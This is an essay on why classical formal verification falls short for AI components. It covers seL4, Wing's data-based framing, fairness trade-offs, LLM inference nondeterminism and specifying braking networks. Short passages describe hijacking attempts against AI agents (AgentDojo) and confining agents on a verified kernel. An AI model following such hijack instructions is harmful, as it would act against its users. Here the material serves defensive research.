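# Assuring AI components in computer systems: why classical formal methods are not enough

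## What does it mean to verify a computer system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written statement of what it must do. Engineers have applied it to processors, device drivers, compilers and operating systems. Like testing, inspection and experience in use, it is a source of assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a required property. Many computer systems now contain AI components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. How far formal verification can work for these components depends on what a proof about a computer system is and what must be in place before anyone can attempt one.

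The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2010) use a one-line program to show that tests can miss bugs even when they cover all the code. The program divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger, computing x/y if x < y and y/x otherwise. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, run every line and take both branches, which counts as full coverage. Yet the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and also when x = −1 and y = 0. Klein and colleagues mention only these two bugs, but there is at least one more, which strengthens their point. In 32-bit arithmetic, dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 overflows, because the answer is one more than the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can represent.

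Testing every input is impractical. Two 32-bit numbers, x and y, have 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than five hundred years to try them all. A proof treats x and y as symbols and covers all the combinations at once. Intel lost $475 million because the first Pentium processor gave wrong answers to a few very rare divisions (Hager, Bryant and colleagues, 2017, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*). The company then built tools that check its arithmetic circuits for all possible data.

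### The form of a proof

Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the classical task as

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the system, or a mathematical model of it, and P is the property it should have. In Wing's example M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks, and P is "deadlock free". A lock is a marker that only one part of the program can hold at a time, so that two parts do not change the same data at once. Suppose one part takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. Usually one of them finishes before the other starts, and nothing goes wrong. But if each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. That is a deadlock, and a tester could run the program for a month without hitting the timing that causes it.

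For this program and this property, a verification tool would return the fatal order of steps as a counterexample, meaning a run in which the system violates P. The programmer might respond by making both parts take A before B. Any part that holds B then already holds A, so it can finish and release both locks, and the other part can go on. This argument covers every possible timing. It is short because the program is tiny. For a real program, the argument runs to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in arguments that long. Machine-checked proofs address this problem by having a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that some tools output a proof along with the answer "yes". This proof serves as a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program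 can check.

The specification is a precise written statement of P. It may prohibit a single behaviour, such as deadlock, or define correct behaviour for every input.

The proof about locks depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else uses them. A plug-in that takes B first can bring the deadlock back, even though the verified program is unchanged and the proof is still valid. Wing therefore gives a fuller form, E, M ⊨ P, in which E is the environment. For one process among several, E is the other processes. For a device driver it is the operating system, and for a controller it is the physical surroundings that the controller senses and acts on. The written assumptions about E make up the environment model, which need not predict the environment exactly. Seshia and colleagues point out that in the classical successes, verifiers usually let the environment do anything within stated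 limits, including things it would never do in practice. A proof that covers these extra behaviours also covers the real ones, but if the model leaves out a real behaviour, the proved property may not hold in practice.

### The seL4 microkernel

The standard example of success with classical formal methods is seL4, the microkernel described in the article by Klein and colleagues. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves everything else, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. When Klein and colleagues verified it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, according to Heiser's article *seL4* (2026). Small size matters a great deal because verification effort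 grows with the square of the specification's size.

Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes, a property called functional correctness. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs people construct. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, and an intermediate, executable specification describes how it does it. They showed that every step the C code can take matches a step in the executable specification, and that every step there matches one in the abstract specification. The proof models user programs as arbitrary changes to whatever memory they can reach, so the theorem holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes, never reads past the end of an array and always returns from a call.

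The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. Designing, coding and documenting the kernel had taken about 30 person-months. The last stage of the proof, from the executable specification down to C, exposed 160 bugs; testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16 of them. Changes were expensive too. One optimisation touched less than 5% of the code and cost about a person-year of new proof, because it violated conditions on which the rest of the proof relied. (AI agents have begun to take over this labour: with their help, a team proved a theorem about the whole of the small teaching kernel xv6 in 102 days, as *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes.)

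Every such theorem depends on a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and tools that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Security engineers also use the term for everything in a system that could bypass its security, which always includes the kernel, even a verified one. Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by using a separate set of tools to prove that the machine code matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, the start-up code, the hardware, and the correct behaviour of devices that write to memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing channels, through which a program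 can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 Foundation advises worrying about a proof's assumptions rather than about bugs in the proof checker. The part of Isabelle that matters is small, and Klein and colleagues estimate that someone could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. Similar proportions hold in a much newer project on the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) rests about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people must trust.

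The specification itself may also be inadequate. In seL4's abstract specification, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does no work. A kernel that idled forever would satisfy that clause. The executable specification rules this out by fixing a priority scheme, but someone had to notice that it was needed. Heiser thinks no proof can establish that a specification has every property people expect of it, because the expectation is informal. Verifiers can narrow the gap by proving further properties of the specification, and for seL4 they have proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, proved the functional correctness, on RISC-V processors, of the version of seL4 in which critical and less critical tasks share a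 processor. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Proofs for multicore machines are still in progress. seL4 already runs in autonomous aircraft and, since 2024, in NIO electric cars.

### Trustworthy computing

Klein and colleagues wrote that security concerns the whole system, including the people in it, and they did not claim that their proof makes seL4 secure for all purposes. The classic statement of this wider concern is the National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), which the US agencies DARPA and the National Security Agency had requested. Its committee called a networked system trustworthy if it does what people require of it, and nothing else, despite disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attack. The committee warned that a system built from trustworthy parts is not necessarily trustworthy. It recommended formal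 methods as a complement to testing, especially for errors that appear only in situations testers are unlikely to try.

The US National Science Foundation began a series of research programmes on trustworthy computing in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", and an internal paper behind it named four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. According to Wing, over two decades of work "trustworthy" came to mean six overlapping properties, which no longer include business integrity: reliability (the system does the right thing), safety (it does no harm), security (it withstands attack), privacy (it protects people's identity and data), availability (it is up when people need it) and usability (it is easy to use). Proof can help with only some of the six, because verifiers can prove only what they can formalise.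 Wing gives usability as an example of a property that no one has yet formalised.

### Where the AI components are

Some AI components are small networks, or even simpler learned models, inside system software. A database index, for example, takes a key, such as a customer number, and returns the record's location. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) observed in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* that an index is therefore already a model that predicts position from key, and that a machine could learn it. If F(k) is the fraction of keys no greater than k, and N records are sorted by key, then the record for k is near position N × F(k). A learned index approximates F from the data and then searches around its estimate. A poor estimate slows the search, but the index still finds the right record as long as the search covers the whole range of possible error. Learned indexes are not yet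 in production use, according to Vashisth, Kemme and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, although *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) describes an early trial on a large industrial system.

Congestion control software decides how fast a computer sends data, so as to fill a network link without overloading it. Sage is a congestion controller that learned by trial and error to maximize a reward, and on average it outperforms hand-written rules. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) found a feasible condition, a fast link that occasionally loses a packet, in which Sage overreacted to the losses and achieved 94% lower throughput than BBR, a hand-designed controller. They also searched for the worst cases of three learned controllers, including Sage, and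 found scenarios in which each one fell 43–64% short of the performance achievable under the same conditions. In such cases, the user has a slow connection even though all the code around the neural network may be correct.

When operators do put learned controllers into service, they generally surround them with rule-based checks and predictable fallbacks, according to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), which cites Google's learned memory allocation as an example of a learned controller in production. AI is also moving closer to the kernel. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write and select policies for Linux's process scheduler and for its page cache, which keeps file data in memory. Its scheduler policies improved on the Linux default by a factor of 2.75 across six workloads.

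Moving machines use perception networks, a second kind of AI component, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into judgements such as "pedestrian ahead". In Wing's reading of the formula, M is the whole self-driving car (including its vision network), P is safety, and E is the traffic, roads, buildings and pedestrians. Graffiti on a stop sign can cause a classifier to fail to recognise it. The braking software then follows its specification, but the report it receives is false, so the car drives on. A verified kernel can keep a fault in the entertainment system from affecting the brakes, but it cannot make the network recognise the sign.

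The newest AI components are language models that call tools. The software around the model treats some of its text output as commands to open a file, query a database or send a message. Operating systems have long checked programs' requests against access rules written in formal languages, which give a definite yes or no. For an AI agent, the rules must often concern the meaning of a prompt or a message, and *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that no formal policy language yet exists for such rules. Present systems use other language models to judge compliance, which introduces chance into the enforcement.

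A verified kernel can still confine AI agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a system that runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment on the verified seL4 kernel. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks mixed with attempts to hijack the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel enforces the boundary of each compartment, so it is still working correctly if an agent with permission to send mail sends a confidential letter to the wrong person.

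The seL4 proof allows user programs to do anything, so it still holds when one of them is a neural network, whatever the network outputs. For the same reason, it offers no evidence that the output is right. But passengers rely on the car and customers rely on the database, and neither deals with the kernel directly. By the 1999 standard, a system that fails to do what they require is untrustworthy whichever part is at fault, so the failure of an AI component is a failure of the computer system.

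### What a classical proof needs

A classical proof needs a fixed system, a written specification and a stated environment. For seL4, the system is a particular version of the source code, the specification is written in Isabelle, and the environment is a list of assumptions and a model in which user programs can behave in any way. None of these was perfect at the start, and the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs. But at each point the team had definite texts that people could read, dispute and correct.

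Seshia and colleagues note that in most traditional applications the system is precisely known, for example as a C program or a circuit in a description language. In an AI component, as Hager and colleagues put it, the actual "program" is the set of numerical weights that training produced. Engineers can copy those weights exactly, but no programmer chose each one for a reason that a verifier could follow. It is also hard to know how to write a specification for "recognises pedestrians", or how to list the assumptions that describe a city street. Wing proposes starting with the data and asking whether D, M ⊨ P, where M is the learned model, P is the property to be verified, and D is both the data used to build the model and the data it will meet in use.

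## What changes when a component is learned from data?

Jeannette Wing published this argument in February 2020, while at Columbia University, and revised it for *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. In D, M ⊨ P, M is only the learned model, not the whole car, and Wing asks what a verifier could prove about it. She expects this task to differ from classical verification for three reasons: people want more properties from an AI system, both the model and the properties are probabilistic, and the model depends on data. The third reason is by far the strongest.

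### Properties that conflict

Wing adds several properties to the six of trustworthy computing: accuracy (how well the system does on new data), robustness (how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input), fairness (whether the outcomes are unbiased), accountability (who or what is responsible for the outcomes), transparency (whether an outsider can see how the system reached them), explainability (whether someone can justify them in terms a person understands), and ethical collection and use of data. She leaves the list open. Transparency and ethics have no formal definition yet and may never have one, so P can cover only part of the list.

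A verifier also cannot simply require all the formal properties at once. Wing notes that a designer may have to give up some accuracy for fairness, and that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a tool flags people who are likely to reoffend. It flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each of two groups, A and B, but reoffending is more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
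| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool satisfies one definition of fairness, predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. It violates another, error rate balance, which requires the groups to have equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of misses. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If a designer raised group B's false alarm rate to 20% by flagging 16 non-reoffenders instead of 4, only half of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, and predictive parity would fail.

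Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the rates of false alarms and misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. The dispute behind the paper concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool for US courts. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In the Florida data both sides were arguing about, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so both claims could be true.

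This conflict also arises without machine learning. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result, which applies equally to human decision-makers. They showed that three natural fairness conditions for risk scores can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that calibrated scores do not rule out equal error rates, contrary to common belief. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Decisions based on such scores can still have equal error rates, for instance if the designer sets a separate cut-off for each group. A small change in the wording of P can therefore decide whether any model could satisfy it.

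Conflicting requirements are an old problem in computing. For example, no distributed database can guarantee both consistency and availability when the network loses messages. The fairness conflict is less familiar in that it depends on the data. If the two groups in the table reoffended at the same rate, the same tool could satisfy both definitions, so a verifier cannot tell from P alone whether the specification is achievable.

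### Where the randomness is

A trained feed-forward neural network is mathematically as deterministic as a sorting program. It performs a very large number of simple calculations. A single unit might multiply its two inputs by 1.5 and −4, add the results and replace a negative total with zero, so inputs of 4 and 1 always give 2. Wing calls machine-learned models inherently probabilistic and writes that the labels on the edges of a deep neural network are probabilities. For an ordinary network that is a mistake, because the labels are weights like the 1.5 and −4 above, which can be any numbers, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

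Many networks end with a step that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. An image might get 0.88 for "stop sign" and 0.12 for "something else", and it will get the same numbers every time. The 0.88 can be called a probability only if about 88% of the images with that score are stop signs, which depends on the images the car encounters. Much of the randomness that Wing describes is in these inputs.

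Training also introduces randomness. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Wing mentions this in a footnote on scientific reproducibility. This randomness does not prevent a proof, because the weights are fixed once training ends and a theorem can be about those weights. But each retraining produces a new M. Even a small change to seL4 could take a lot of work to re-prove, and retraining can change every weight.

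Language models add randomness when they produce output. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then usually drawing one with a pseudo-random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows that this step is a deterministic function of the weights, the text so far, the drawing procedure, the generator's state and the numerical details of the machine. In an AI agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Given the same customer complaint, a support agent might ask a question in one run and pass the case to a human in another. Fixing the random numbers removes this source of variation, but a web page or the customer's account can still change between runs.

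Users can also turn off the random drawing by setting the "temperature" to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary, although in principle they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

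The cause begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. The order varies mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. A busy server therefore adds the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. Thinking Machines ruled out a common explanation, that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical bits when repeated 1,000 times. When two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. With software that kept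 the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

So for a deployed language model, M includes the software that runs the model as well as the weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware at temperature 0 and changed only the serving software. In the most extreme case, one model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%, but the spread was under six percentage points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the variation came from default settings that engineers can correct, and some from rounding. The model with the widest spread also varied by 8.9 percentage points in how often it resisted attempts to get round its safety training. In *Inference for Reasoning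 Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the serving software's code for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. This altered the generated text for 39 to 55% of prompts, although different wording need not mean a different final answer.

Classical verification is well suited to this problem. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) formally specified repeatability. On a fixed model and installation, two requests with the same prompt and initial random-generator state must produce bit-identical scores at every position that both reach. They tested the "deterministic" modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang. On a small Gemma model, all four configurations failed in every category of test. In the category that varied the size of the pieces in which the server processed the prompt, none of the 90 comparisons for vLLM's mode matched.

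Qin and colleagues then built a server, Vosti, and proved that it meets the specification. A machine-checked proof covers the scheduling of requests and the reuse of stored results. An automatic analysis of the graphics code shows that each request gets the same operations in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The compiler for that code remains in the trusted computing base. Vosti passed all 5,488 test comparisons, and it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, though more slowly than either server's default mode. Operators can also limit the overhead by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system whose overhead grows with the share of such requests, whereas SGLang's deterministic mode has an overhead of up to 56%.

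Unrepeatable answers are thus an old problem in a new setting. The deadlock in Wing's example also appears only with unlucky timing, and verifiers have dealt with such programs for decades. The theorem about Vosti has a familiar limitation too, since a server that gave the same wrong answer every time would satisfy it.

Wing's point about probability is stronger for P than for M. "Never deadlocks" is true or false of each run, whereas "reads at least 99.9% of frames correctly" describes an average. Verifiers have had tools for probabilistic properties since well before deep learning, and Wing sees the logics behind them as a starting point. Combining such a property with a classical proof is harder. At 30 frames a second, a network that misreads one frame in a thousand makes a mistake every 33 seconds on average, while a proof about the braking software may assume that the reports it receives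 are always right. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, singles out this combination as difficult and adds that probabilistic guarantees rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

### Data in the place of the environment

Wing suggests that data may be the more significant difference. Her formula requires developers to state their assumptions about the unseen data, the part of D that M will process only in use. They might describe this data as a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input. The mean and variance are enough to specify a bell curve, but nobody has a comparably short description of the distribution of street photographs.

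Developers must also decide what the proof should quantify over. A classical theorem covers every input. A useful vision network gets some inputs wrong, so its developers ask how often it errs, and the answer depends on the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind turns up. If the network misreads a single photograph of a stop sign, its accuracy is zero on the distribution that contains only that photograph. Requiring at least 99% accuracy on every distribution therefore means requiring the network never to be wrong, which it cannot achieve. Learning theory gives a related reason not to demand a proof for every distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that learning is hopeless if the training data and the data in use have no relationship.

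Wing concludes that developers must specify a class of distributions over which P should hold. For robustness, the class might contain every image that differs from a given one by a small amount in each pixel. She is more interested in including meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening the image. The right class depends on the task. A network that finds cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars at the factory should not. For fairness, the class might contain all populations "similar" to the one in the training data, so that a recruiting tool remains fair for next year's applicants.

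*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, including Wing, 2020) examines one such class, in which the people in the training data stay the same but each person's weight changes. On the COMPAS data, a classifier built to be fair gave favourable predictions at rates that differed by at most 2 percentage points between groups. After reweighting, the gap was at least 20 points, even though the distribution of each individual feature barely changed. The paper then presents a training method that aims for fairness under every weighting, but this method reduced accuracy.

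Their definition also shows how easily such a class becomes too large. It includes every possible weighting of the training data, even one that counts only a single accepted person from one group and a single rejected person from the other, which makes the gap in acceptance rates 100 percentage points. Read literally, the definition therefore allows only classifiers that treat practically everyone alike. But the class is also too small, because no weighting can add a kind of person who is missing from the training data.

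### The circle and two ways out

Any specification of unseen data rests on assumptions, and Wing asks whether they might be the same assumptions used to build M. Suppose developers train a car's vision network on daytime photographs, then specify D by fitting a distribution to those photographs. Neither the training data nor D includes night, so a proof could succeed even though the car fails at dusk. Wing compares this to classical verification, where people must assume that E and P are correct and often revise them during the process. She suggests two ways to avoid this circularity.

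One option is to check D separately, for example with statistical tests. Some learning algorithms have guarantees only if their inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and no finite sample can establish that they do. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) addresses this by pairing a learner with a test that checks only what the guarantee needs. For classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, it is enough to check certain averages, such as means, variances and higher-order moments. For some more complicated classifiers, the paper proves that any such pair needs time exponential in the number of input features, far more than learning alone.

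Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to data that may have changed since training. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the place of use. It either rejects, because it has detected a change, or returns a predictor whose error in use is, with high probability, at most

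opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest training error that any network of the chosen type achieves, λ is the lowest combined error that a single network of that type achieves on the old and new data, and ε is a small margin. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs, apart from a mild limit on the size of the labels. But the algorithm never sees the new labels, so it cannot measure λ. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, the patients look the same and the test passes, while many of the right answers have changed. λ is then large, and the guarantee says little. Statistical checks can shrink the assumption about unseen data, but some of it always remains.

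Wing's other suggestion is to begin with a specification small enough for people to check by reading it, and then refine it. A team might start with one junction in dry daylight. When verification finds a failure, the team tightens D if the scene could not really occur, and retrains M or weakens P if it could. Later they add rain and start again. Wing takes the idea from a classical method that starts with a rough model of a program and adds detail when a counterexample turns out to be impossible. Wing's version works only while D stays readable. It also needs a new notion of counterexample, which Wing leaves as an open question, because one misread image does not refute a claim about an average. A counterexample could be a whole distribution on which the claim fails, as it did on the reweighted COMPAS data.

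The circle is old, but the classical way out of it, a broad environment model like seL4's, works less well for learned components. When the class of distributions D is too wide, a property of a learned model usually becomes false or can be satisfied only by a useless model. Engineers who verify brakes face a mild form of this problem, since no brakes can stop a car on a frictionless road, but they can state a minimum friction and measure it. Developers of learned components have no comparable way to measure whether next year's street scenes will belong to the stated class.

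The change most clearly new in kind is that the data D also supplies part of the meaning of P, which the environment never did in a classical proof. For a vision network, "accurate" means that the output matches the labels people gave to images. If the labellers consistently overlooked people in wheelchairs, the network may learn to overlook them too, and testing on data from the same labellers would not reveal the error. No separately written specification of "pedestrian" exists to expose it, which is why Seshia and colleagues count specification among the main challenges for verified AI.

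## How can one specify what an AI component should do?

Specification is one of five challenges that Seshia and colleagues set out for verified AI, in a paper they first published in 2016 and revised a year later:

1. Modelling the environment, when nobody can list everything that matters in, say, rush-hour traffic.
2. Writing formal specifications for tasks such as telling people from other objects.
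3. Modelling the learned component itself, which has a huge number of weights and may change as new data arrive.
4. Building tools fast enough to train, test and verify such systems, including for properties that involve probabilities and other quantities.
5. Designing systems that meet their specification from the start, rather than checking them afterwards.

A verifier needs a specification and an environment model before starting work, so the first two challenges decide whether there is anything to prove.

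### From the whole car to the network

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses automatic emergency braking as its example. A neural network classifies camera images, and a conventional controller applies the brakes if there is an obstacle ahead. Specifying the network alone would require a formula that separates images with an obstacle from images without one. The formula would have to cover 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and anyone who could write it would not need to train a network. The difficulty comes from the task, so a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no specification for it either.

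Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest specifying the whole system instead. "The car always stays more than 5 metres from any obstacle" is precise and does not mention images. Regulators also specify whole systems. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. The brakes must intervene at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian and 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Track tests use a mannequin instead of a definition of "pedestrian". Only 11% of the 2023 systems in one insurance institute's test avoided the mannequin in every condition, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency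 Braking Rule* (2024).

Some arithmetic turns the requirement on the car into one on the network. Suppose the car travels at speed v, takes t seconds from the camera image to full braking, slows by a metres per second every second, and must stop m metres short of a person standing in the road. The network must then recognise the person at a distance of at least

d = m + vt + v²/(2a)

At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and typical values for the brakes, this gives:

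| | Dry road (a = 8) | Wet road (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 9.7 m | 9.7 m |
| Braking distance | 23.6 m | 37.8 m |
| Margin | 5 m | 5 m |
| Latest acceptable detection | 38 m | 53 m |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a much fuller derivation, for a demonstration braking system that runs in a simulator at up to 70 km/h. The system's top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out braking for nothing, which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract. A radar detects objects ahead, and once a collision is less than 4 seconds away, the network must classify the object as a pedestrian or not. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, so by the calculation above it has about 2 seconds, or 20 camera images,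 before it reaches the 38-metre limit.

SMIRK's developers set numerical targets for this period. The network must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Consecutive images are almost identical, so a network that misses someone once is likely to miss them again. If misses were independent, a 7% rate would be harmless, since the chance of 20 in a row would be less than 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. The five-image rule is meant to limit streaks of misses, but a network that never recognised one pedestrian in a hundred could still meet all three targets if it did well on everyone else, and SMIRK would not brake for that person. A further requirement, that the network must work whatever a pedestrian looks like, forbids this, but it has no numerical target to test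 against.

Unlike the distances in these requirements, the percentages do not follow from physics. SMIRK's developers took the 93% from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) and then checked that their network could achieve it. To derive a percentage, they would have needed an acceptable rate of collisions and an estimate of how often people step into the road.

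The derivation also does not protect a person who steps out 20 metres ahead, because no network could have recognised them at 38 metres. On a dry road, the car would hit them at about 53 km/h. SMIRK's developers accept this and require only that the car slow down as much as possible when it cannot avoid a collision. They also restrict the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to operate) to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. That pedestrian must be upright, so the requirements do not cover someone who has fallen over in the road.

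What I would call the main gap is that the word "pedestrian" is still in the derived requirement.

 38 metres is where the network must be right, but the arithmetic gives no account of what being right means.

Dreossi and colleagues search automatically for situations in which the car's safety depends on the network. They simulate the car once with a perfect classifier and once with a classifier that is always wrong, and they test the real network only in situations where the car is safe with the first and crashes with the second. In their model a radar measures distances up to 30 metres, so when one network failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, the error made no difference. When another network missed a stationary car 40 metres ahead, the simulated car, travelling at 25 mph, crashed, but a miss at 50 metres and 28 mph was harmless. In a second simulation, a network with 95%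 accuracy had to detect cows, and most of the misread images they tried led to a collision.

### Data as the specification

In SMIRK, the simulator's catalogue of figures determines what counts as a "pedestrian". It contains men and women in casual or business clothes, male road workers, and boys in jeans and a sweater, but no girls. As is common in machine learning, labelled examples replace a written definition. They specify the correct output only for the inputs they include, and the network infers the rest.

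Developers can at least write a specification for the data. The one for SMIRK requires images of pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly hidden. A reviewer can check a dataset against this list and would notice that girls were missing. But a complete dataset does not guarantee that the network has learned the right thing.

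Another option is specification mining, in which a program infers a specification from examples or from the behaviour of existing software. Seshia and colleagues think such a "likely" specification is good enough for testing a learned component, as long as the specification of the whole system is exact.

### Boolean and quantitative specifications

Classical specifications are Boolean, so each run of the system either satisfies them or does not. Machine learning developers usually work with a number to maximise or minimise, such as a reward or a cost. Signal temporal logic, the language that Dreossi and colleagues use, allows both readings of one formula. The 5-metre rule becomes

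G (dist(t) > 5)

where G means "at all times" and dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t. On the Boolean reading, a run whose smallest distance is 5.1 metres passes and one with 4.9 metres fails. On the quantitative reading, the score is the smallest value of dist(t) − 5, so the two runs score 0.1 and −0.1. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula. Scores make it easier to find failures, because a search program can keep changing the conditions in whichever direction lowers the score.

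Such scores combine differently from ordinary rewards. A typical reward adds up several goals, so a driving program might gain more from a faster journey than it loses by passing too close to a cyclist. In signal temporal logic, the score of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, so a large margin on one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. When the requirements have different units, the size of the score is less meaningful because someone has to decide how many metres of distance are worth one degree of steering, though that choice does not affect the score's sign.

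### Networks in system software

Networks inside system software are often easier to specify, because their inputs are a few numbers with a clear meaning. For a learned database index, a useful specification is that it predicts the position of every stored key to within e places. Until the keys change, the developer doesn't need a proof and can run the model on all the keys and record the largest error. Databases also estimate how many records a query will return, to plan the search. Nobody knows the right number in advance, but a query for customers aged 20 to 40 cannot return fewer records than one for ages 20 to 30. This property, called monotonicity, is easy to state precisely but weak, since a network that always gave the same estimate would satisfy it.

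Experts have written specifications of this kind for indexes, memory allocators and job schedulers, but they tend to cover only a small part of what a network does. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from data instead. It trains a decision tree, which splits the inputs by simple thresholds until the examples in each group have similar labels. Each group then becomes a rule that if the inputs are within certain ranges, the output must be within a certain range.

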